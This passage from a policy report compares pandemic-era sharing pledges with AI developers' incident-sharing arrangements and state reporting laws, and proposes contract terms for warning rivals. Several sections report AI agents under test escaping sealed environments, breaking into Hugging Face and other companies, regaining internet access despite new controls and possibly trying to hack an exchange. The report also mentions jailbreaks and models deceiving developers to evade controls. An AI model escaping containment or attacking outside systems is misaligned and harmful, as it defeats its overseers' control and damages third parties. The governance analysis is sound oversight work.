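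Promises with a clear end date tended to end more cleanly. Six promises ended at a time that outsiders could check: Medtronic's, the Open COVID Pledge, the Japanese declaration, Gilead's free licences, and those of the Medicines Patent Pool and CARE. No company is known to have retracted any of them. The length of four others depended on "the outbreak" or "the pandemic". Moderna retracted one, Oxford did not carry out another for its vaccine, and some publishers may have broken a third by restoring paywalls early. The fourth, by Harvard, MIT and Stanford, has no clear end.

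This is the most striking pattern in the table, but the dates may not have caused it. Firms willing to name a date also tended to have little at stake or to have kept their best markets out of the deal. A date can also shorten a promise, as the cut-off in the Open COVID licences did. But a date clearly lets users know how long they have and makes an early withdrawal obvious.

Signatories of the Wellcome statement mostly kept their promise to make papers free, which any reader could check, but fell short on sharing data, which few people checked. One funder told Chiarelli and colleagues that it did not have the tools to check data sharing. Monitoring therefore seems to have been important, although free access was also easier to deliver.

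Evidence from clinical trials suggests that a public appeal does little by itself. Merson, Ndwandwe and Malinga (2022), in *Promotion of data sharing needs more than an emergency*, looked at whether researchers registering trials planned to share individual participants' data. In 2020, researchers planned to do so for 13.7% of COVID-19 studies and 11.7% of studies of other diseases. The proportion varied far more by place, reaching 50.3% for trials that recruited in sub-Saharan Africa.

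But being watched did not stop Moderna, which publicly announced its change of policy and then filed public lawsuits. Patent pledges are easy to monitor because a company can break one only by suing or threatening to sue. In the model's terms, q was close to 1 and P was too small. Members of Responsible Care had neither outside checks nor real penalties, so their record cannot separate the effects of the two. Moderna's case suggests that checks without penalties are not enough when a lot of money is involved.

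Funding mattered for promises that required work. Six drug companies took part in both CARE and the Gates Foundation's announcement about compound libraries. CARE was well funded, while the announcement came with no budget for delivering the samples. Only CARE left a public record of results, but it also had a contract, so funding may not be the only reason.

The successor to WHO's technology pool also has funders. WHO lists the main ones as Belgium, the European Union and Spain, with in-kind support from China and France. In contrast, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention summarised new COVID-19 research every week from April 2020 but stopped in December 2021, well before the emergency ended. Some of the people Chiarelli and colleagues interviewed thought research collaborations begun in the pandemic would last only if they could attract funding.

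Funding is not the only factor in whether a promise lasts. The American computing reserve would also need legal authority, according to IDA's *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* (2025). Funders also choose projects they already expect to continue, so some funded promises might have lasted anyway. Patent pledges, which cost almost nothing to keep, ended on schedule regardless of funding.

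Commercial value seems to have determined what firms were willing to offer, and funding seems to have determined whether they kept promises that took work. Legal form and monitoring would matter most when a company wanted to escape its promise, but there was only one well-documented case of that during the pandemic. There is no good reason to think careful drafting would have brought Pfizer into a vaccine pledge.

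### Did the promises work, or were they publicity?

The pledges may have done their job and ended when they were supposed to. Contreras argues that such pledges suit sudden outbreaks, in which extra producers can relieve a shortage, better than long-term problems such as cancer.

The free papers are the best evidence for this reading. Chiarelli and colleagues compared how often policy documents cited COVID-19 research and earlier research on similar diseases. In their most cautious calculation, a measure of the share of papers cited rose from 3.6 for the earlier research to 13.0 for the COVID-19 research among papers connected with signatories. Among other papers, it rose from 3.5 to 6.6. They call it "likely" that the statement contributed to this, although some versions of the calculation were not statistically conclusive. Policymakers may also have preferred research from well-known funders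 and journals for reasons unrelated to free access.

The antiviral licences and the computing consortium also had users and ended, or began to charge, in an orderly way. The large patent pledges ended as designed, but nobody has shown that they were useful.

A more cynical reading is that the promises were mainly publicity. Pinsent Masons notes that emergency statements can bring immediate good publicity. Contreras himself observes that small companies in the Open COVID Pledge could make their products look good by appearing beside some of the world's largest corporations. He also lists motives for earlier pledges that have little to do with charity, including heading off government action and pleasing employees. Some observers speculated that Moderna made its pledge to calm a dispute with the National Institutes of Health over patent ownership.

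The Open COVID Pledge seems to have gained few members after its first ten weeks, but this is only weak evidence that companies joined mainly for publicity. Companies seeking publicity would join early and then lose interest, because the publicity comes with the announcement and the work comes later. But companies that sincerely wanted to help would also have joined early, and then had little to do except not sue.

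Promises that required firms to give up resources are better evidence of motive. Members of the computing consortium gave up machine time, and CARE's companies gave staff and molecules for five years. These firms also gained publicity, and probably contacts and future customers. Their mixed motives aren't a problem for the people who received the computing time, but they are for anyone who has to rely on the promise later, because publicity gives a company little reason to continue once attention fades.

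The promises may also have left lasting habits. Chiarelli and colleagues expected preprints to remain common but rapid peer review to slow down again, since reviewers could not keep up the pace. A publisher told them that opening its coronavirus papers did not mean it would open everything else. The researchers also suggested that organisations could reuse the procedures they had built in 2020 in the next emergency, which is reasonable but can't be tested until one occurs.

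The table lists four promises as succeeded, fully or partly, and each passed to an organisation with work to do outside COVID-19. eLife wanted to change how journals review papers, WHO wanted vaccine factories in poorer countries, drug companies wanted antivirals for other pandemics, and the National Science Foundation had AI researchers who needed computers. None of the four was a patent pledge. The habits reading is therefore true of a few arrangements, and probably of preprints in some fields, but not of the promises in general.

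### How far the comparison can be trusted

The table has only 22 rows, and only Moderna's shows a clear retraction. Even that row would not count as one if Richards had accepted Moderna's argument that its pledge had already ended by July 2021. Promises with a clear date were also often cheap to keep or covered by a signed contract, and there are too few cases to separate these effects.

The firms in the table also chose whether to make these promises. Companies that expected a promise to be expensive mostly did not make one, so we cannot infer from the good record of the Open COVID Pledge how Pfizer or 3M would have behaved if they had joined. In Responsible Care, by contrast, King and Lenox found that companies with poorer records were more likely to be members. In both cases, comparing members with non-members mixes the effect of the promise with the reasons for making it.

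The pandemic hardly tested the part of the model in which firms shut out a competitor that withholds information. Only CARE and the COVID R&D Alliance involved regular sharing among competing drug companies, and neither is known to have caught a member hiding something important. Firms might also hesitate to exclude a competitor, because they would lose access to whatever it knew. A competitor that expected them to hesitate would have less reason to share than the formula suggests.

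## What AI developers have promised to share, and how they have kept it

AI developers have had a regular arrangement for sharing information since March 2025, and in the summer and autumn of 2026 several had damaging information to report.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit industry body concerned with the safety and security of the most capable AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. All six have signed a voluntary agreement to share information with one another. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

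- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. One example is a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.
- Threats are attempts to break into models or manipulate them. Members can share who is behind an attempt, the method and the traces it leaves.
- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

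The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to set the scope of its information sharing. Because competitors who exchange information risk breaking antitrust law and giving away trade secrets, the Forum kept the scope narrow and limited what members may do with the information they receive. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, detecting attacks, testing models for dangers and training models to close known safety gaps.

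The Open COVID licences also limited use, but a patent owner could see what a product on sale was for. Nobody outside an AI company can see what its researchers do with a rival's report, and a detailed account of how a model carries out cyberattacks might help them build a more capable model. The limit on use probably does more to satisfy the members' lawyers than to stop a member that wants to cheat.

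### Sharing, reporting and responding

In the same brief, which dates from May 2026, the Forum separates three activities that people often treat as one.

| Activity | When it happens | Who is involved | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuously, usually before anything goes wrong | Developers, researchers and governments tell one another | Learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | After an event that meets a set definition | A developer tells a government body | Oversight |
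| Incident response | As soon as somebody identifies an incident | The affected developer's staff and the outside help they call in | Containing and repairing the damage |

The Frontier Model Forum keeps information-sharing among its members separate from mandatory reporting to regulators because a rule that suits one can damage the other. If a company had to report a near miss to a regulator whenever it mentioned one to other members, it would mention fewer. The Forum told a US government workshop that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

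This is a sensible way to collect near misses, which are valuable mostly because there are many of them. But it means the Forum cannot take a serious problem to a regulator, as the nuclear operators' institute did.

The three activities also leave a gap when a developer has just discovered an incident and its rivals face the same danger. Information sharing, as the Forum defines it, is generally not a response to "a defined triggering event". Incident reports go to governments. For incident response, the Forum lists lawyers, technical consultants, security contractors and government agencies that a developer might call on, but not other developers. Even the permitted use called "incident response" covers only planning in advance. Members are free to warn one another during an incident, and may have done so, but the Forum's published accounts mention no event that would oblige them to and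 no deadline for a warning.

### What outsiders cannot check

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported in a progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that its members had "successfully shared" the information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had used this information to prepare guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It also planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other developers of frontier models.

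Three months later the Forum called the first year's results promising and reported "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms. Its public accounts omit most of what a cautious rival would want to know.

| Question | What the Forum has made public |
|---|---|
| How much have members shared? | Types of information, but no numbers |
| How quickly do they share it? | No deadline and no record of delays |
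| Has a member refused to share something? | Nothing |
| What happens to a member that holds back? | No penalty |
| Can a member leave and keep what it has learned? | No exit terms |
| Who receives the information? | The six members, with a planned trial for others |

Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because a public list of jailbreaks would help attackers. But the members could publish a yearly count of items shared, or the typical delay before sharing them, without helping attackers. The members presumably know more than outsiders, but even they cannot tell whether a rival is hiding an incident nobody else has seen.

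The model of sharing set out earlier predicts that a firm with no penalty to fear and little chance of discovery will share information when it has little to lose by doing so and keep quiet otherwise. The examples the Frontier Model Forum gives fit this prediction. A company usually loses little by sharing a jailbreak, because outside users often find it too and it may work on several companies' models. This is only weak confirmation, though, because the Forum would also keep quiet about any embarrassing disclosures its members had made to each other. The Forum's *Publications* page runs to the end of July 2026, but its most recent accounts of the agreement date from May and June, before the incidents that would have tested it most.

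The Forum is also limited by its membership, which does not include xAI or any of the Chinese companies that release the strongest open models. A warning shared only within the Forum would not reach these companies unless the planned trial extended to them.

### Sharing against copying

Members have a strong shared interest in stopping "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on the answers of a more capable one, and it has many legitimate uses. It becomes adversarial when somebody does it on an industrial scale and against the terms of the company that owns the stronger model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all published complaints about it in February 2026, and the Forum issued a brief on it the same month. In April, some members reportedly began sharing information to detect it.

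In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives why the Forum regards copying as a safety problem. A copy acquires much of the original's ability but not its safeguards. If the copy's maker releases it openly, anyone can use it without a company watching for misuse. Meserole also warned that foreign rivals could use copying to speed up their AI programmes.

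The commercial reason is at least as strong, because copying lets a competitor acquire cheaply what these companies spent heavily to develop. Sharing information about copying also does them little harm. A company that reports an attempt to copy its model is not admitting to a serious failure, and each company gains from the others' vigilance because a copier that one developer blocks may move to the next. Since safety and profit both favour cooperation against copying, it is weak evidence of whether a developer would tell its rivals that its own safeguards had failed.

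Even here the companies were unsure of the law. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what they may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. If competitors jointly identify customers and then all refuse to serve them, this can look like a boycott, which antitrust law restricts. The drug companies that pooled their test results in 2020 had less reason to worry because they were not deciding whom to do business with.

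### Duties to report incidents to governments

Governments have begun to require what the Forum leaves voluntary, but to benefit themselves rather than other developers. The table is based mainly on a comparison of the laws as of 28 July 2026 by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

| Rule | Status | Who receives the report | Deadline after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 | European AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
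| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From 1 January 2027 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk |
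| US voluntary framework | Since June 2026 | Federal government | None, because it concerns access to models before release |

The European rules require the most detail. The code of practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act, requires an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Reports must give the root cause and the chain of events. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have signed the code. Meta has not, so it has to show that it complies with the Act by other means.

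The state laws are very similar. According to the IAPP's *The new frontier*, New York amended its act in March 2026, three months after the governor signed it, to bring it into line with California's. Some differences remained, including New York's shorter reporting deadline. In California, a large developer that fails to report an incident can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the largest fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company that feared losing customers by reporting an incident could easily decide that risking the fine would be cheaper.

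The federal framework helps officials learn what a finished model can do, but it is not designed to reveal what went wrong while a company was training it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the June 2026 executive order lets companies voluntarily give the government access to their models before release. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. In June 2026 the government used export controls to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, which may make developers more careful about what they volunteer.

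METR lists no duty under any of these laws to warn other developers. California's Office of Emergency Services can show companies' reports on the internal use of their models only to staff with a specific need to know, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. From January 2027, the office will also send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on critical safety incidents, which the law firm O'Melveny notes will be anonymised. Rivals might therefore learn about a February incident only the following January, without learning whose model was involved. That could still help them design safer systems, but it would come too late to stop the same attack.

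### An incident below the threshold

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the agent was its own. Models it was testing had escaped a sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently without being told to.

The officials who administer California's reporting law say it did not cover this incident. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

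Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. The three state laws share one definition of a "critical safety incident", with four categories:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real. This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
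3. A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Nobody was hurt, so only the last category could apply. Arnold and Llerena think that the models may have deceived OpenAI and that the test was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. They doubt that the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They also object that a company needs to investigate before it can answer such questions, but reports are supposed to prompt an investigation.

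The law's definition of a reportable incident is too narrow, because it excludes the July incident, which was not minor. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, and the Forum warns that broad definitions can flood officials with reports of minor incidents. But OpenAI has asked California for a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, also concludes that California will have to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

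OpenAI's public disclosure helped at least one competitor. Anthropic searched its own records for signs that its models had also reached the internet from sealed tests (Tech.co, *AI Models Are Breaking Free*). On 30 July, just over a week after OpenAI's disclosure, it announced that its models had broken into three companies earlier in the year without anyone noticing (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Meta disclosed similar incidents.

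Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI, and looked for it only after learning about OpenAI's. This is the best available evidence that sharing information about an incident is useful to rivals. An earlier warning might have prompted an earlier search. According to Mission Local, OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, although it may not have recognised what it was at the time. In the published accounts, neither company mentions OpenAI privately warning its rivals before July.

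### The pause of September 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the July attack and announced the pause on 18 August, together with new protocols to keep its models under control. Its largest planned training runs of one kind remained on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 20 September a research model gained limited access to the internet despite the new controls, and OpenAI stopped running its most capable models.

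OpenAI published a technical report on 25 September, which Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) describes in detail. The company acknowledged a gap in its network restrictions, explained how the model had got through it and promised not to resume training until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. Training restarted on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, with internet access blocked (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026).

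By the standards of the promises made in 2020, this disclosure was quick and useful. OpenAI published it five days after the event, within California's 15-day limit but later than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois will allow. The law probably did not require it. The explanation was specific enough for other developers to check their own systems for the same gap. Because it was public, it also reached xAI, Chinese developers and independent researchers, who would not have received a warning shared only within the Forum.

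Outsiders can't confirm whether OpenAI warned its rivals before publishing. The Forum agreement would probably have allowed a warning, because it lists model autonomy as an example of a capability of concern, though a faulty network restriction is a weakness in a company's testing system rather than in a model. The agreement did not require a warning. Five days matter if a competitor is running similar tests with the same weakness, and OpenAI would have given up little by warning rivals early, since it was about to publish the details anyway.

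This case is limited evidence of how developers behave without outside scrutiny. By September, California's attorney general had announced an investigation into the July attack, members of Congress were demanding OpenAI's records, and independent researchers were looking for more incidents. Transluce, a research organisation, reported signs that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about it. Reuters had already linked OpenAI's agents to an incident in May that the company had not disclosed.

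The victim of an AI agent's attack may notice it and report it, but a new jailbreak may be known only to the developer that discovers it. OpenAI's record is therefore evidence about incidents that outsiders can see, and it is much harder to judge how developers handle the rest.

Outside investigators had limited access even to the July attack. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, study only the activity from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked, so they could describe what the models did but not judge whether OpenAI should have acted or warned others sooner.

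### Earlier commitments and their revisions

AI developers had already made broader promises in July 2023, when seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to share information on managing AI risks with other companies, governments and researchers. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and graded all 16 companies on their public behaviour.

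OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The worst results were for protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because the researchers could count only what it had disclosed.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 companies eventually signed. They promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would assess severe risks and when they would hold a model back. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework, just as they can check whether a journal has removed a paywall, but it is harder to check whether the company follows it. CSIS found the Seoul commitments among the lightest of the nine sets of rules and proposals it compared, and suggested that companies prefer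 flexible frameworks because these let them keep making their own decisions.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both used that flexibility to change their frameworks, because they worried about being held back by limits that their competitors did not follow. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready, arguing that stopping would do little good if its competitors carried on.

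Changes can also make a framework stricter. After the July attack, OpenAI began rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework. One reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), was that it had concluded a forthcoming model might have reached the critical threshold for hacking ability. Like Labrador's owner in 2020, OpenAI acted after an event that had damaged its reputation.

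The state laws have changed the legal status of these documents. A large developer in California has to publish a framework, and METR notes that the state can fine the developer up to $1 million each time it fails to follow that framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on identifying, responding to and externally reporting critical safety incidents. A promise in such a document is stronger than the one in Moderna's press release, because a public authority can enforce it without showing that anybody relied on it.

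But enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that could be fined for breaking a precise commitment can write a vague one instead, or revise its framework before the commitment becomes inconvenient. From 2028 Illinois will require independent auditors to check every year whether large developers have followed their frameworks, but the auditors will not check whether the models are safe.

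### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond exchanging warnings and ran their internal safety tests on each other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both published their findings that August. Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than its own to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models refused less often but made more mistakes.

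A developer can keep quiet about a weakness it finds in its own AI model, but not about one that a competitor finds and publishes. In the model's terms, tests by competitors raise the chance of discovery without a regulator. Both companies also got a free examination by experts who had no reason to overlook their flaws.

The exercise used models already on sale, so neither company had to show the other an unreleased system. Because the incidents of 2026 mostly involved models under test, extending the exchange to unreleased models would address a greater danger, but it would also show each company what the other was about to launch.

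The same companies are now planning something more permanent. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026) and that they wanted to create a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, said the work had been going on for weeks and the companies did not need an antitrust exemption (Digi.no, *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*). Lehane's statement is more confident than Meserole's request for guidance three months earlier, though a company can want clearer rules without needing an exemption from them.

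*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new body is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* adds that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. But FINRA's authority comes largely from the government. The law requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them and is supervised by a federal agency. A body that developers could leave at will would be closer to the chemical industry's early safety code.

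## Terms that would make a promise to share during an AI incident credible

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, or a legislature, could write rules for developers to warn one another about AI incidents, but the ten terms below are meant for a contract between developers. Each addresses a weakness in the 2020 promises or in the incentive model, in which a company hides a damaging fact unless its rivals will probably find out and it would then lose more than it saved by hiding it.

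### What to share, and when

A contract needs to list the information members must share, because a general duty to be open lets each company decide what counts. The Wellcome statement asked for data without defining it, and the researchers who measured compliance each had to choose their own test. After an AI incident, rivals need to know which safeguard failed and when, what signs of misuse to look for, what harm has occurred and which temporary fix works. The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, includes a checklist that developers could adapt. Its nine groups of questions cover, for example, how somebody first noticed the problem, which version of the model it affects and how far the repair has progressed. The contract should also list what members must not exchange, such as prices, customers' names and launch dates.

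A fixed list of what to share will miss unforeseen incidents. Members could revise the list every year and add a general duty to share whatever a rival needs to check its own systems, with penalties only for withholding listed items. Sharing in unforeseen incidents would still depend on goodwill, as it does in all incidents now.

The duty also needs a trigger that outsiders can observe. Moderna and its rivals could not agree on when a pandemic ends, and no agency declares AI incidents at all, so the contract has to rely on events that leave a record:

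- A developer reports an incident to any government.
- It switches off or replaces a safeguard outside its normal schedule.
- It halts a training run or a test for safety reasons.
- A customer, researcher or victim sends it a credible warning.

A company might postpone a repair to avoid setting off the second or third trigger. An outsider's warning would still start the duty to share, whatever the company did next. For failures that only the company knows about, the contract could add a trigger based on the severity rating in the company's internal records, which auditors can read later. But a company can understate the rating, so no trigger fully covers an incident that only one developer knows about.

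Once the duty starts, a developer should have 24 hours to send a first notice and 72 hours to send the details. Most of the pandemic promises without deadlines could not be called late, including the drug companies' offer of their compound libraries. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a short deadline produces unreliable reports if it assumes that the company has already found the cause, so the first notice should not have to include the cause. "This safeguard has failed, so check yours" is enough, and a developer should be free to withdraw a mistaken notice without penalty.

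The duty to send updates should end when every recipient has closed the gap or confirmed that it is unaffected, and after a year at the latest unless the members extend it. AstraZeneca, by contrast, could apparently decide for itself when its no-profit period ended. Recipients should keep the right to use what they have learned, unlike the researchers who had to remove articles from their datasets when the PubMed Central licences ran out.

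### A contract that nobody can revise alone

Moderna could withdraw its pledge because, in the High Court's view, it had not made a contract. AI developers should therefore sign a contract in which each promises to warn the others in exchange for the same promise, and each pays a deposit. A developer could leave only with a year's notice, and it would still have to warn the others about anything it found before leaving. The contract should renew automatically, because firms have less reason to cooperate when they can foresee the end of an agreement.

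Fewer companies will sign a binding contract than a statement of principles, just as Chiarelli and colleagues expected specific targets to deter some signatories. Developers could reduce the fear of going first by agreeing that the contract takes effect only once, say, four of the largest have signed. That would not bring in a company determined to stay out, as most vaccine makers stayed out of the Open COVID Pledge. But a narrow promise from four companies would be more useful to a rival than a vague one from twenty, because the rival could plan around it.

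### Who receives the warning, and who keeps the details

Each member should have a named person on duty at all hours who can change or suspend a safeguard without waiting for a committee. A warning that reaches a policy department on a Friday evening may do no good until Monday. In 2020, WHO received more manuscripts than it could handle, and the Open COVID Pledge named no recipients.

More recipients also mean more chances of a leak, so the contract could set two levels of detail. Everyone who uses the safeguard would get the short notice, the signs of misuse and the fix. The full account of how the safeguard failed would go only to the engineers who need it to make a repair.

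Sensitive details should be kept by a neutral organization that sells no AI models and doesn't depend on any single member for its money. The computing consortium had no arrangement for confidential data in 2020, so it could accept only work that researchers were willing to publish. A neutral organization could pass on a warning without naming the company that sent it, which would spare that company much of the embarrassment, though rivals may guess which one it was.

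A central store of failed safeguards would be an obvious target for thieves, so it should hold as little as possible and delete the details once members have made their repairs. For the permanent record, a company could file only a digital fingerprint of its report, a short code computed from the text. The code reveals nothing about the contents, but it lets an auditor confirm later that the company had written that exact report when it filed the code.

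### Finding out who stayed silent, and making it expensive

Most funders that answered the Wellcome evaluators had not checked their own compliance. Members of an AI agreement could combine four ways of detecting withholding. Outside auditors could sample each member's incident records once a year, and members could test one another's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. The holder could compare what members told it with what they told governments. Employees could also report hidden incidents to the holder, under a contract in which their employer promises not to punish them.

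Auditors would see valuable secrets, so members could have them read the records on the company's premises and remove nothing. A company that wants to hide something can avoid writing it down, so members could also treat a missing record as a breach. Auditors would still be far from certain to detect a breach, so the size of the penalty matters.

Moderna retracted its pledge in full public view, so detection alone is not enough. Rearranging the incentive model's condition gives the smallest penalty that would make a company share:

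P ≥ C/q − d(r − c)/(1 − d).

As before, C is the cost of sharing, q is the chance of discovery, d is the weight on next month, and r − c is the monthly gain from the arrangement. The table uses the earlier invented numbers. Its last column shows the case where legal protection and a neutral holder have cut the cost of sharing a serious incident from 20 to 12.

| State of the arrangement | Chance of discovery (q) | Penalty needed if sharing costs 20 | Penalty needed if sharing costs 12 |
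|---|---|---|---|
| Firms expect it to last (d = 0.9) | 0.5 | 22 | 6 |
| Firms expect it to last (d = 0.9) | 0.9 | 4.2 | None |
| It is about to end (d = 0.3) | 0.5 | 39.1 | 23.1 |
| It is about to end (d = 0.3) | 0.9 | 21.4 | 12.5 |

In the first row, cutting the cost of sharing by 8 cuts the necessary penalty by 16, because the penalty must be twice as large to deter a company that expects to escape it half the time. Legal protection may therefore be the easiest way to make a modest penalty work, even though it looks like a favour to the developers.

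American courts usually refuse to enforce a contract term that punishes a breach, but they will enforce a reasonable estimate of the loss it causes. Members could set the deposit at roughly what it costs rivals to discover and repair a failure late. If that is too little to deter a breach, a public authority would have to impose the rest of the penalty. A developer could also write its duties under the contract into the safety framework it has to publish in California, where the state can fine it for breaking that framework. The fine is far too low to deter companies of this size, but it would not depend on a private contract.

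### A budget and regular drills

The drug companies' promise to share their compound libraries had no budget. A warning system needs money for the holder's staff, the auditors and an office staffed at night. Members should pay several years' costs in advance, so that a company cannot quietly weaken the system by cutting its contribution.

Members should also practise responding to incidents. Twice a year the holder could send out an invented incident without notice and publish how long members took to respond. Companies may treat drills as paperwork, and after a few years without an incident somebody will propose dropping them. The American computing reserve had the opposite problem, because officials held an exercise and a workshop for it when it had no machines. Drills are useful only if the people taking part could act on a real warning the next day.

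### Antitrust law

Legal doubts may have kept some companies from using the Open COVID licences, and lawyers at AI developers have similar reasons to hesitate before approving a warning to a competitor. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), before 2015 a company that reported a flaw in its own systems could expose secrets to competitors, attract antitrust scrutiny or face shareholder lawsuits.

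US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Courts condemn a few kinds outright, such as price-fixing, and judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs in detail an agreement's harms and benefits to competition. An agreement to share warnings of failed safeguards has little to do with prices or output, so a court would very probably apply the rule of reason. But public safety is a weak defence under either test. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

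Companies have also lost some official reassurance. In late 2024 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines relied on older policy statements, also withdrawn, that set out "safety zones" for some information exchanges, which the agencies were unlikely to challenge (American Action Forum, *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*).

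Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason they do not collaborate more. It quotes Meserole's testimony that Forum members had not even discussed how to counter copying of their models. The article's writers helped shape a bill on the subject, so they have a stake in the claim, but *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Anthropic had also asked regulators for guidance.

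Others think the companies are exaggerating the antitrust obstacle. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave them more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned whether they were sincere in asking for both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

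Much of this argument concerns agreements to limit AI development, which the exemption that Ferguson criticised would allow, rather than agreements to share warnings. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports that a lawsuit in September 2026 accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. An agreement to build less is much riskier than an agreement to tell a rival that its filter may be broken. The contract can separate the two by requiring members to give warnings and forbidding them to decide together how to respond. Each recipient would choose for itself whether to repair a model, withdraw it or carry on.

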